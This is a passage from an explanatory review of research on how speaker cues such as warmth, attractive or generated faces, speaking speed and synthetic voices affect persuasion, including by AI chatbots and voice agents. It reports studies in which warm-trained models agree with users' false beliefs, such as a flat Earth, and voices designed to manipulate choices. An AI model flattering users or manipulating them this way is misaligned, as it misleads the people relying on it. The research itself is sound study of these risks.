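One explanation Yazan and colleagues offer is that the plain assistant seemed cold but competent. They cite a 2022 study in which people who wanted to be accurate were persuaded more by cold, competent sources than by warm, incompetent ones. Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy. Participants rated the plain assistant highest for unbiased information, honesty and integrity (5.1 on a 7-point scale, against 4.8 or 4.9 for the others), but the difference was not significant. Emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent, as emoticons do in formal messages. Its praise and personal references may also have made people suspect it wanted something from them.

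References to a participant's background also lengthened the average answer from about 98 words to 119 without adding anything about the budget. Irrelevant information can weaken the impression that relevant information makes, but the references added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without reducing its effect, so length can't explain the whole pattern. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a friendly tone but seem out of place in a neutral one. They didn't ask participants whether the answers seemed natural or manipulative, so these explanations remain untested.

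Participants rated the neutral versions of the assistant 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint, and the warm versions 5.4, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with a friendlier one. Current chatbots are polite by default, and adding warmth to an already friendly assistant may have less effect than adding a little to a cold one.

Greetings, praise and emojis are also a limited form of warmth. People usually seem warm because they listen, notice what is worrying someone and respond to it, and this assistant did none of that. The city was fictional, so a bad decision would have had no consequences for participants. People who consult a chatbot about a diagnosis or a divorce may respond differently to warmth.

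### Where warmth has helped

Yazan and colleagues cite a 2020 study of a chatbot that asked people to donate to charity, in which people who found the chatbot warmer donated more. This is only a correlation, and people who have just given money may think more kindly of whoever asked for it. But warmth may help a request for a donation more than an argument about a flood budget, because someone deciding whether to give is partly deciding how to treat the asker and may care less about the asker's competence.

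The same team found a clearer effect in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), where people used a chatbot to look up information. Warmth made them more likely to agree with the chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had tools for checking them. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person, as some always did and others never did. *Personalized to Persuade* describes the effect of warmth as subtle, indirect and present mainly when people were uncertain. Participants in the Harborview experiment might have been less affected because being wrong about an invented city had no consequences for them.

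Brief experiments may also underestimate the effect of warmth, because people usually come to like someone over repeated meetings. Half of the Harborview participants finished the study, including the questionnaires, within about 12 minutes. The Italian participants described earlier kept fairly stable convictions over four weekly conversations, so repeated contact doesn't guarantee growing influence. But that study can't isolate the effect of warmth, and four conversations are few compared with the daily use that companion chatbots encourage.

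### Training models to be warm

Training a language model to be warm can change the content of its answers, whereas adding a greeting or an emoji leaves an argument unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer, for example with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping the facts the same. They then *fine-tuned* (further trained) five language models on the rewritten replies.

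The warm models made more mistakes on questions with verifiable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 4.9 points for trivia, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 for common misconceptions and 8.6 for medical questions. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

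The gap grew to 11.9 points when a user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when a user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they're right. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs *sycophancy*.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in general. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. The researchers also fine-tuned three models on direct, emotionally neutral versions of the same replies, and these models performed about as well as before or better. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

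One possible cause is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Another is that human raters reward warm answers during training even when the answers are wrong. If so, developers might reduce the problem by training models on kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. But the risk also exists outside experiments, since OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o over concerns about sycophancy.

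These results make warmth harder to study as a speaker cue. A warm-trained model and its original version might differ in their claims as well as their manner, which would confound a comparison of how well they persuade people. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the arguments in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models' accuracy, not whether people believed them.

### Agreement as a source of trust

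A sycophantic chatbot would produce little attitude change in a standard persuasion experiment, because it agrees with what users already think. But that agreement could still give the chatbot influence over users later, on subjects where they have no opinion.

The simple model of credibility described earlier, in which a speaker tells the truth with probability r and otherwise guesses, shows how agreeing with a user can make a chatbot seem more reliable. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot's r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the chatbot asserts something he is already 90% sure of. A chatbot with an r of 0.8 would agree with him 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one with an r of 0.2 would agree 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). He should now think there is a 59% chance that his chatbot is the more reliable one. After five such agreements on separate subjects, he should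 think the chance is 85%.

His reasoning is sound only if the chatbot would sometimes have disagreed with him. If it agrees with whatever its users believe, it would have given him the same five answers however poor its information was, so he should still put the chance at 50%. He can't tell whether it does this without testing it, for instance by asking the same question again while pretending to hold the opposite view.

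## Physical attractiveness and generated faces

A speaker's looks affect an audience before she speaks. The *halo effect* is the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality, such as a beautiful face, has other good qualities too. If a physician who warns against late meals is beautiful, her listeners may think she is smarter and more confident than a plain colleague with the same training, but they won't necessarily eat earlier. In most studies of attractive faces, including AI-generated ones, people rate the person in a picture. Far fewer studies measure whether that person can change their minds.

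### What people infer from good looks

"What is beautiful is good" was the title of a 1972 paper by Dion, Berscheid and Walster, and it became the usual summary of the halo effect. A 1991 meta-analysis by Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues, *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…*, found that people credited attractive strangers with better personalities and more successful lives, by about half a standard deviation on average, but that the effect varied greatly with the trait. It was largest for social competence, intermediate for dominance, adjustment and intellectual ability, and near zero for integrity and concern for others. The physician's looks should therefore make her seem more socially skilled and somewhat more intelligent, but should do little to reassure people who suspect she wants to sell blood-sugar monitors.

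Attractive and unattractive people may also differ in grooming or expression. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, reduced this problem by applying an AI beauty filter to photographs of 462 people. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten pictures and never saw the same person both with and without the filter. The filter raised average attractiveness from 3.57 to 5.01 on a 7-point scale. The study's regression results imply that sociability ratings rose by about 0.7 points, intelligence by 0.5 and trustworthiness by 0.3, again the smallest gain. Participants saw only a face, and Eagly and colleagues found that the stereotype's strength depended partly on whether people had other information about the person.

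The inferences people draw from attractiveness are mostly wrong. *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think* (Feingold, 1992), a second meta-analysis, found generally trivial links between attractiveness and measures of personality or mental ability. Social skill was a partial exception, perhaps because people treat good-looking children and adults better, which gives them more practice.

### Chaiken's petition study

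The best-known evidence that attractive people are more persuasive is Chaiken's 1979 field study, *Communicator Physical Attractiveness and Persuasion*. Student volunteers, some attractive and some not, approached other students on campus and argued that the university should stop serving meat at breakfast and lunch. They then asked the students for their opinion and for a signature on a petition. About 41% of the students approached by attractive volunteers signed, compared with about 32% of those approached by unattractive ones. Students approached by attractive volunteers also agreed more with the proposal.

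Signatures on a petition are stronger evidence than ratings, but Chaiken could not assign faces to people at random. She had tested the volunteers in the laboratory beforehand, and the attractive ones spoke faster and more fluently, had better grades and test scores, and thought more highly of themselves. Any of these differences could have won signatures. Feingold's results suggest that the difference in test scores may have been specific to these volunteers, but it is plausible that attractive people are generally more socially skilled. The 9-point gap therefore includes the effect of any skills and confidence that go with being attractive, so an avatar with the same face would not necessarily have the same advantage.

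### When looks are evidence and when they fail

Advertising researchers distinguish products by whether people buy them to look better. Praxmarer's *How a presenter's perceived attractiveness affects persuasion for attractiveness-unrelated products* lists lipstick, acne concealer and treadmills as products people buy for this reason, and pain relievers, home computers and pens as products they buy for other reasons. According to the *match-up hypothesis*, an attractive presenter helps mainly with the first kind. A Macmillan psychology textbook points out that a supermodel's looks have no bearing on the merits of an energy drink, but a muscular man's physique is an argument for the exercise machine he recommends.

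A presenter's looks are evidence for a product only to the extent that they result from using it. Clear skin is some evidence that a cream works if the presenter had acne before using it, but no evidence if she never had acne or never used the cream.

Experiments give the match-up hypothesis mixed support. In a 1990 study by Michael Kamins, an advertisement for a luxury car did better with the actor Tom Selleck than with the less conventionally handsome Telly Savalas, while for a home computer the choice of actor made no difference. However, the two actors differ in much besides looks. In a 2000 study by Till and Busler, attractive endorsers produced better attitudes and higher purchase intentions than unattractive ones for both cologne and pens, even though looks are irrelevant to pens.

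The classic experiments on involvement test only indirectly whether looks matter less to people with a stake in the issue. In 1980, Chaiken varied a speaker's likability rather than his appearance, and the advertising study by Petty and colleagues used famous athletes, who appeal to people for more than their looks.

Good looks can also count against a speaker. Gulati and colleagues cite research in which people judged attractive strangers to be vainer, more egotistical and more materialistic, which could make an audience suspicious of their motives. Envy may matter too. Agthe, Spörrle and Maner (2011), in *Does Being Attractive Always Help?*, found that people favoured good-looking candidates of the opposite sex but not those of their own, apparently because they saw the latter as a threat. Both findings concern judgements of people, and neither establishes that attractive speakers lose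 arguments because of envy.

Extra attractiveness may also help only up to a point. Before Gulati and colleagues applied their filter, differences in attractiveness accounted for 33% of the variation between faces in perceived intelligence, and afterwards for only 4%. For trustworthiness, the share fell from 18% to 7%. The filter could have caused part of the fall by making the faces more equally attractive, but Gulati and colleagues think the main reason is *saturation*, meaning that beyond a certain level more attractiveness adds little. The halo was also weaker than a gender stereotype. People found the women more attractive than the men but judged them less intelligent, and the filter widened both gaps.

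### Do generated faces look more trustworthy?

During the 2020 US election campaign, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress with a computer-generated face, and Twitter verified the candidate's account. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) describes this case and tests how convincing such faces are. The study used 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a *generative adversarial network*, which trains one neural network to produce images until a second can no longer distinguish them from real ones. It matched these with 400 real faces by age, race, gender and general appearance. People classified the faces correctly 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, and 59% of the time after training.

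A further 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness. The generated faces averaged 4.82 out of 7 and the real ones 4.48, Scientific American reported. Nightingale and Farid suggested that generated faces are closer to the average human face, which people tend to trust. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that smiles don't explain the difference, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5% against 58.8%).

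Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested that idea by measuring 478 points on each of 1,200 faces. Generated faces were closer to the average, but averageness is at best part of the explanation. When the researchers divided the faces into 24 groups by source, gender and race, more average faces looked more trustworthy in only ten of them. Thirteen groups showed no reliable relationship, and among real East Asian men, more average faces looked less trustworthy.

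Most image generators newer than StyleGAN2 are *diffusion models*, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In an experiment by McGuire and colleagues, described in Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, diffusion faces averaged 4.70 for trustworthiness, faces from the older, StyleGAN2 kind of network 4.36 and real faces 4.03. Yet people found the diffusion faces less realistic than those from the older network. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), participants correctly told real faces from diffusion faces about 65% of the time.

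### Generated faces are usually better-looking

Generated faces have a larger advantage in attractiveness. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people rated the attractiveness of white faces shown in greyscale with the hair cropped out. Generated faces averaged 4.58 out of 7 and real ones 3.55, although the researchers had matched them on age and facial structure. The real faces came from a research database and the generated ones from a commercial website, so some of the gap may come from comparing research volunteers with faces made for commercial use.

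Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They asked 27 image generators for images of people of various backgrounds in eight occupations, such as nurse and construction worker, without mentioning beauty. American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of these images and of photographs of real people. The photographs averaged 3.10 out of 7, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Software that predicts attractiveness suggested that the gap was shrinking with newer versions of Midjourney and OpenAI's image models, but human ratings did not confirm this. In those ratings, Midjourney's gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points between versions 6 and 8, and OpenAI's fell only from 2.06 to 1.81.

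Developers may make generated faces more attractive without aiming to, because they often tune image generators on people's preferences between pictures, and people may prefer a picture because the person in it is attractive. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a way to test this. Participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. If people rank the photograph of the more attractive person higher, the quality of the image generation can't be the reason.

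Image generators also beautify some groups more than others. In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, the attractiveness software gave its lowest scores to faces generated from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people. The software may itself be biased, but the gap between its scores for white and Black faces was larger for generated faces than for photographs. A company that accepts a generator's first suggestion for an avatar may therefore get a more flattering face for some groups than for others.

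These studies compare invented people with real ones, whereas *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared generated portraits and professional photographs of the same people. An app generated the portraits after learning each person's face from several photographs. In December 2023, 817 American adults saw either portraits or photographs of the same 12 people. Captions credited either an AI tool or a photography agency, regardless of the picture's actual source.

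People rated the generated portraits 0.21 points higher than the professional photographs as pictures, on a 7-point scale, but didn't rate the person shown significantly higher. Ratings of trustworthiness rose by 0.12 points on a 9-point scale (95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.34), and a combined rating of attractiveness, likability and warmth rose by 0.11. An AI caption lowered the rating of the picture by 0.15 points and hardly changed the ratings of the person. The professional photographs were already flattering, so replacing a poor snapshot might have raised the ratings more. But the result suggests that generated strangers look better mainly because of the faces the systems invent, rather than because a generated picture in itself makes people seem more trustworthy.

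### From rating a face to being persuaded

Researchers have done little to test the separate question of whether a speaker with an attractive generated face changes more minds. One reason not to assume so is an experiment by Teschke and Mierke, in which people watched a company presentation as if they were at a job fair. An attractive presenter got better ratings for herself and for the presentation, but opinions of the company improved only marginally, and viewers recognised no more of the content afterwards.

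A hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues also found that attractiveness affected impressions more than decisions. They showed 570 adults profiles of job applicants, some with real faces and others with generated faces chosen for their beauty. The generated faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the real ones, but they raised trustworthiness ratings by only 0.13 points and employability ratings by 0.16. Participants recommended 84.8% of the applicants with generated faces for an interview and 82.5% of those with real faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

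The beautiful generated faces had a clearer effect on how participants judged real people. Participants who had seen them put forward fewer of the real applicants they also assessed (72.5% compared with 77.4%) and trusted those applicants less. The generated faces may have raised the standard for judging ordinary ones, although they also differed from the real faces in polish and mix of backgrounds. If this happens outside the laboratory, beautiful avatars could make human advisers less persuasive without being more persuasive themselves.

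Studies of avatars also often collect only ratings. *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (2025), for example, varied the gender and clothing of health-app assistants and measured how warm, competent and attractive they seemed and how comfortable people felt sharing personal information. *Whale You Go Green?* did measure attitudes, but people may find an avatar more attractive because they agree with it, rather than the other way round.

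*The Influence of Avatars on Online Consumer Shopping Behavior* (Holzwarth, Janiszewski and Neumann, 2006), an older marketing study, comes closer to a direct test. It found that adding an avatar as a sales agent improved shoppers' attitudes to the product and increased their intentions to buy it. An attractive avatar worked better for shoppers moderately involved with the product, and an expert avatar for highly involved ones, much as the two-route models predict. But these avatars could not hold a conversation as current AI systems do, and the finding concerns intentions to buy rather than actual purchases.

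*Virtual influencers*, computer-generated characters with social media accounts, also advertise products for a fee. Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2024), in *Making Sense?*, found that these characters' endorsements were less effective when they relied on touch, smell or taste than on sight or sound, apparently because people find it hard to imagine the characters feeling or tasting anything. The same doubt ought to apply to beauty products. A human presenter's good skin may be partly due to the cream she recommends, but a generated face's perfect complexion is no evidence that the cream works, because the face has never used it.

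## Speaking speed and voice

A talking avatar has a voice as well as a face, and a voice has speed, loudness, pitch and *intonation*, the rise and fall of pitch across a sentence. Psychologists have studied speed the most, partly because they can change it while keeping every word the same. Suppose the physician gives her two-minute talk on late meals at 174 words a minute. At 113 words a minute, the same talk would last just over three minutes, and at 202 it would take about 1 minute 43 seconds. (How quickly an AI system can write is a separate matter, since it affects how much the system says and not how it sounds.)

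### Two explanations for fast talk

The best-known evidence that fast talkers are more persuasive comes from Norman Miller and colleagues. In 1976, they had people listen to a message about the dangers of coffee at either 102 or 195 words a minute. Listeners agreed more with the fast version and found the speaker more credible. Miller and colleagues concluded that people take speed as a sign that a speaker knows the subject.

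However, 102 words a minute is very slow, so the result may be better evidence that slow speech hurts a speaker than that fast speech helps. In a 1979 study that fits this reading, Apple, Streeter and Krauss altered recordings of men answering interview questions and found that listeners judged slowed-down speakers less truthful and less persuasive. The listeners rated the speakers, but the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The ratings also depended on which question the men were answering.

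Later results conflict. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*. They list eleven studies in which faster speech could increase persuasion, including the one by Apple and colleagues, and three that found no general advantage. Other studies found that fast talkers seemed more condescending, or less polite, kind and dependable. To vary speed, some researchers asked a speaker to talk faster, which can also change pitch and loudness, and others compressed a recording, which can make it sound unnatural.

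A second explanation for why fast talk persuades is that it leaves listeners no time to argue back. If listeners take speed as a sign of expertise, a fast speaker should gain agreement whether her arguments are good or bad. If it stops them from thinking, speed should help weak arguments and hurt strong ones. A 1986 study by Moore and colleagues found this second pattern.

### How Smith and Shaffer separated them

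In 1991, Stephen Smith and David Shaffer tested the explanations by varying whether listeners already agreed with the message. The United States had recently raised its legal drinking age to 21, which most students disliked. PsyBlog's *Talking Fast May Be A Sign Of Intelligence And Has Other Advantages* (2022) describes how some students heard an argument for keeping the age at 21 and others heard an argument against it, at a slow, intermediate or fast pace.

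According to the PsyBlog account quoted in *How To Speak Persuasively*, the students who heard the unwelcome case were most persuaded when the speaker talked fast and least persuaded when he talked slowly, and the order was reversed for the welcome case. If fast speech worked as a sign of expertise, it should have helped both messages. Lack of time to think explains the reversal better, since students who disliked the message would have used the time to find objections, and those who liked it would have thought of more reasons to agree.

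Credibility might still have had an effect too small to notice. Smith and Shaffer (1995), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, therefore varied how much the issue mattered to listeners, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the speaker talked at 180 or 220 words a minute.

At the faster speed, listeners distinguished less between strong and weak arguments, whether the issue was highly or moderately relevant to them, so speed did interfere with thinking. Faster speech also increased agreement, but only among moderately involved listeners, and the increase was statistically linked to how credible they found the speaker. Both explanations were therefore partly right, and the moderately involved listeners seem to have used the arguments and the cue together, as both two-route models allow.

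### Too slow and too fast

Most of these experiments compared only two or three speeds. Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range, using software that changes a recording's speed without changing its pitch or intonation. In their first experiment, 332 Canadian students heard a woman argue that universities should cut tuition fees for students who work part-time for their university. Some heard strong arguments, such as that classes would be smaller, and others heard weak ones, such as that the campus would look better.

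The table shows how confident the speaker sounded and two signs of how carefully people listened. One is roughly how much of the variation in attitudes was due to the strength of the arguments, and the other is the share of their thoughts that listeners considered relevant to the message.

| Words a minute | Speaker's confidence (1 to 7) | Variation due to argument strength | Relevant thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
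| 113 | 2.95 | 3% | 56% |
| 148 | 4.70 | 15% | 76% |
| 192 | 5.89 | 10% | 81% |
| 197 | 5.39 | 6% | 75% |

When speech was very slow, the speaker sounded unsure and argument strength had little effect, perhaps because listeners were bored or tired. Argument strength mattered most at 148 words a minute and less at the two fastest speeds. The exact turning points are doubtful. The two fastest speeds differ by only five words a minute, which few listeners would notice, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the half-point drop in confidence between them.

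This also helps explain why Miller and colleagues found a clear advantage for fast speech. Their two speeds were close to the slowest and fastest in the table. The speaker sounded much more confident at the fastest speed than at the slowest, though her confidence rating peaked at a speed in between. In the Canadian experiment, agreement was also about a point higher on a 7-point scale at the fastest speed than at the slowest. But in a second experiment, with 307 students in Spain, faster speech did not reliably increase agreement overall.

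Guyer and colleagues then combined six experiments with 3,958 participants. The influence of argument strength again rose and then fell as speed increased, but the evidence for this curve was modest for such a large sample (p = 0.031). Speed had a much clearer effect on self-reported comprehension. People said they could follow the speaker about equally well up to her natural pace of 174 words a minute, and noticeably less well at faster speeds. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, speed no longer predicted how much argument strength mattered. This suggests people weigh arguments less at high speed because they can't keep up, but they rated their comprehension after hearing the message, so the ratings may partly reflect what they thought of it.

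Talking much faster than normal may therefore help a speaker with a poor case, but a speaker with a good case has reason to avoid it.

The best pace may also depend on what the speaker wants. Scientific American describes a 2011 analysis by José Benki and colleagues of phone calls inviting people to take part in surveys. Callers did best at about 3.5 words a second, or 210 words a minute, which is faster than any speed in the table. A survey invitation contains little argument, so it may not matter much if listeners understand less of it. Callers who paused often did better than perfectly fluent ones, and varied pitch made no difference. The callers chose their own pace, so those who spoke at 210 words a minute may have been better at the job in other ways.

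Knowledge at Wharton's *How Speaking Slower Influences Consumer Behavior* describes research by Giovanni Luca Cascio Rizzo and Jonah Berger in which people who spoke slightly more slowly in conversation seemed more empathetic, and others liked them more. Berger's explanation is that a slower reply suggests the speaker is thinking about what to say. A voice assistant may therefore seem more expert at one pace and warmer at another.

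### Sounding confident

Speaking fast is one of several ways to sound confident. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) conclude in their review, *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, that confident people speak faster, louder and at a lower pitch, and let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence. Listeners hear the same features as signs of confidence.

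A confident voice can be evidence that the speaker is right. In a study the review describes, people answered trivia questions aloud, and when their answers were wrong, they used rising intonation twice as often as falling. Listeners would often have been right to trust answers with falling intonation more. But this depends on speakers letting their doubts show. If a synthetic voice ends every sentence with the same falling tone, listeners can't use its intonation to judge whether a sentence is true.

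Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019), in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, studied how a confident voice persuades by varying how carefully people thought about a message. In the first experiment, 394 people heard a speaker who talked fast or slowly and ended sentences with a falling or rising tone. Among people who thought little about the message, vocal confidence changed attitudes directly, as a simple cue. Among those who thought carefully, it still influenced attitudes, but indirectly, by making their thoughts about the message more favourable.

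The thesis *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, which includes the experiments, reports that a second one found the same two processes when only pitch varied. The low-pitched version sounded more confident and was more persuasive than the high-pitched one.

Sounding confident can also make people listen more closely, which doesn't always help the speaker. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, gave people no particular reason to think hard about the message or to ignore it. In three experiments, falling intonation increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. People presumably thought a speaker who sounded sure of herself was worth listening to, and then noticed whether her arguments were good.

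These researchers chose the vocal features themselves, by editing recordings or directing the speaker. Van Zant and Berger (2020), in *How the Voice Persuades*, instead studied what people do with their voices when they want to convince someone. Speakers who were trying to persuade talked louder and varied their volume more, which made them sound more confident and increased their influence. Scientific American reports that listeners were influenced even when they said they knew what the speaker was trying to do. One possible reason is that someone who wants to persuade can also be sincerely confident, so recognising the attempt gives a listener little reason to ignore the confidence.

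### Male and female voices

If low voices sound more confident, women may be at a disadvantage. Men's voices typically range from 85 to 180 hertz (vibrations a second) and women's from 165 to 255. *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* describes an experiment on how much a candidate's policies must change to offset voters' preference about pitch. The average voter's bias was larger for male candidates, but about five times more persistent for female ones. A woman with a disfavoured voice would therefore have to move much further towards voters' policy views than a man with one. However, the experiment concerns choosing a candidate, which voters can do without adopting her opinions.

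Research on political discussion often finds that women have less influence than men. Women and men may differ in the words they use, how they sound and who listens to them, so ordinary conversations can't show which difference matters. Combs and colleagues (2023) separated some of these factors in text chats between Democrats during the 2020 presidential primary. The partners discussed which candidate was most likely to beat Donald Trump, and each saw an avatar that showed the other as a man or a woman, sometimes incorrectly.

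When the avatars matched the speakers' gender, men had more influence than their female partners. Labelling a man as a woman reversed that gap, but labelling a woman as a man did not help her. The listener's gender explained much of the men's advantage. Men and women were about equally persuasive with female listeners, and neither had much influence on men. Women in mixed pairs had the harder task because they were always talking to a man.

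The same AI caller can speak in a male or a female voice, so researchers can change the voice without changing the system. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, Busby and colleagues (2026) had about 4,300 American adults talk by phone with an AI agent that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agent always had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave it a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Overall, the gender of the voice made no difference to persuasion.

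The study's abstract also reports a penalty for female voices, but not male ones, when they took political positions at odds with gender stereotypes. This result is less certain than the overall one because it concerns only some of the conversations. If both results hold, either the penalty was too small or too rare to affect the average, or female voices did slightly better on other positions.

The voice may also have changed what the agent said, for example if people interrupted a female voice more often or raised different objections. Any resulting change in persuasion would be an indirect effect of the voice. Combs and colleagues' results suggest this is plausible, since men became easier to influence when their female partners believed they were talking to another woman.

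Both studies indicate that a mismatch between a speaker's apparent gender and what people expect can reduce influence, but they differ on which speakers are affected. Men labelled as women lost influence in the text chats, while female voices had less influence on the phone. The chats were between members of the same party who wrote their own messages, whereas the phone agents argued for assigned positions, so there is no reason to expect identical results.

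Companies that make automated calls also have to choose a voice. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls, and studied features such as emotional tone and the voice's apparent age and gender. They conclude that a voice's effect depends on how well it suits the social context of the call. A company looking for one voice to use everywhere could therefore miss differences between kinds of call.

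### Synthetic voices designed to manipulate

The largest reported effects of a synthetic voice come from one of the smallest studies, with 36 participants. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used female voices speaking Mandarin Chinese to steer people towards a product or a false answer to a question. They made the voices sound authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant.

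An authoritative voice raised the target answer's share of people's choices from 22.7% to 77.3%, and the target product's share of shopping choices from 2.9% to 61.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe the second change as an increase of 2,027.6%, a figure that is so large mainly because the starting share was so small. In percentage points, the two increases are similar, at about 55 and 59.

These effects may be smaller in everyday use. Participants were choosing between unfamiliar options for an experiment, so they had little else to base their choice on. An emphatic voice can also hint at which option the speaker recommends, as bold type would in a list, and following a hint is easier than giving up an opinion. With only 36 participants, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

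The differences between voices are more plausible. Moderate versions of the emotional and friendly voices often worked better than exaggerated ones, and exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. People preferred an authoritative voice for answers to questions and a more emotional one for shopping. They often didn't notice that the voice was influencing them.

A synthetic voice can also imitate the listener. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun discusses a study she co-authored, which found that people are more persuaded by voices similar to their own. A human salesperson can do little to match a customer's voice, but a company with recordings of the customer's voice commands could in theory use them to create an advertisement in a similar voice. A close copy might have a different effect from a similar voice, especially if the customer recognises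 it.

### Spoken debate and the comparison with text

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether spoken conversations with GPT-4o changed British adults' views on feminism. The 616 participants first rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then talked with the model for about ten minutes, with either side able to interrupt. The researchers told the model to defend one of the two positions if it could, or gave it no position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views without talking to the model.

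Compared with the control group, people who heard the case that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view, and people who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points towards "too far". When the model had no assigned position, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On a 0 to 100 scale, these shifts would be about 10, 4 and 4 points. They are within the range of the text experiments described earlier, though the topics and control groups were different.

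The voice can't explain why one side did so much better, because the researchers did not vary it between positions. The arguments are a more likely explanation. The model introduced new evidence in 98% of the conversations in which it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% of those in which it argued the opposite. When people disagreed, it engaged with their reasons 83% of the time when defending the first position but 25% of the time when defending the second, where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's training made it better at defending the first position. They add that there may also be fewer widely accepted arguments for the second.

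The model was sycophantic in at least 87% of the conversations in every group, by the researchers' definition, which includes softening a disagreement until it no longer challenges the user. Users found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, but their opinions did not move more. The estimated difference was −0.05 points (95% confidence interval about −0.54 to 0.44). The interval is wide because few conversations were free of sycophancy. It includes effects larger than the whole shift towards "too far", so the result is weak evidence that sycophancy makes no difference to persuasion.

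Frantzi and colleagues had no text group, so they can't tell whether the model would have been more or less persuasive in writing. They call the evidence comparing voice and text agents sparse. The closest comparisons didn't measure persuasion. The small *Future You* experiment measured hope and found no advantage for voice over text. In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, an agent seemed nicer when it delivered praise itself and more intelligent when the praise appeared only as text.

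Research on scam calls suggests that a realistic voice may matter less than people fear. According to SecureLogix's *The Script, Not the Voice, Is What Makes AI Voice Phishing Work* (2026), people complied with AI callers because of persuasive wording, not because the voice sounded human. But this comparison is between voices, not between speech and text. Readers set their own pace and can reread a claim that seems wrong, while listeners have to keep up with even a robotic voice. If that difference affects persuasion as fast speech did in the experiments on speed, speaking instead of writing would help an AI system most when its arguments are weak.

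## Whether speaker cues or information drive AI persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion have used text chats, in which the model has no face or voice. There are two main explanations for why these chats change minds. One is that models persuade with information, because they can draw on broad knowledge and quickly find facts relevant to a particular person's beliefs. The other is that they persuade through cues, by seeming expert, confident, friendly or impartial.

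Suppose a chatbot argues against late meals. If information explains its influence, it should lose most of that influence when researchers stop it from mentioning evidence, and little when they make it less friendly. If speaker cues explain its influence, friendliness and reputation should matter a lot, and vague arguments should work almost as well as good ones. But some results fit both explanations, since a chatbot that makes more claims gives people more to think about and may also impress people who notice only how much it says.

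### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Its three experiments covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for nine minutes on average. The table shows how many points each method added to the shift in opinion.

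| Change to the model | Points added |
|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies each time | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising its arguments | 0.4 |
| Training it on persuasive conversations | 0.3 |

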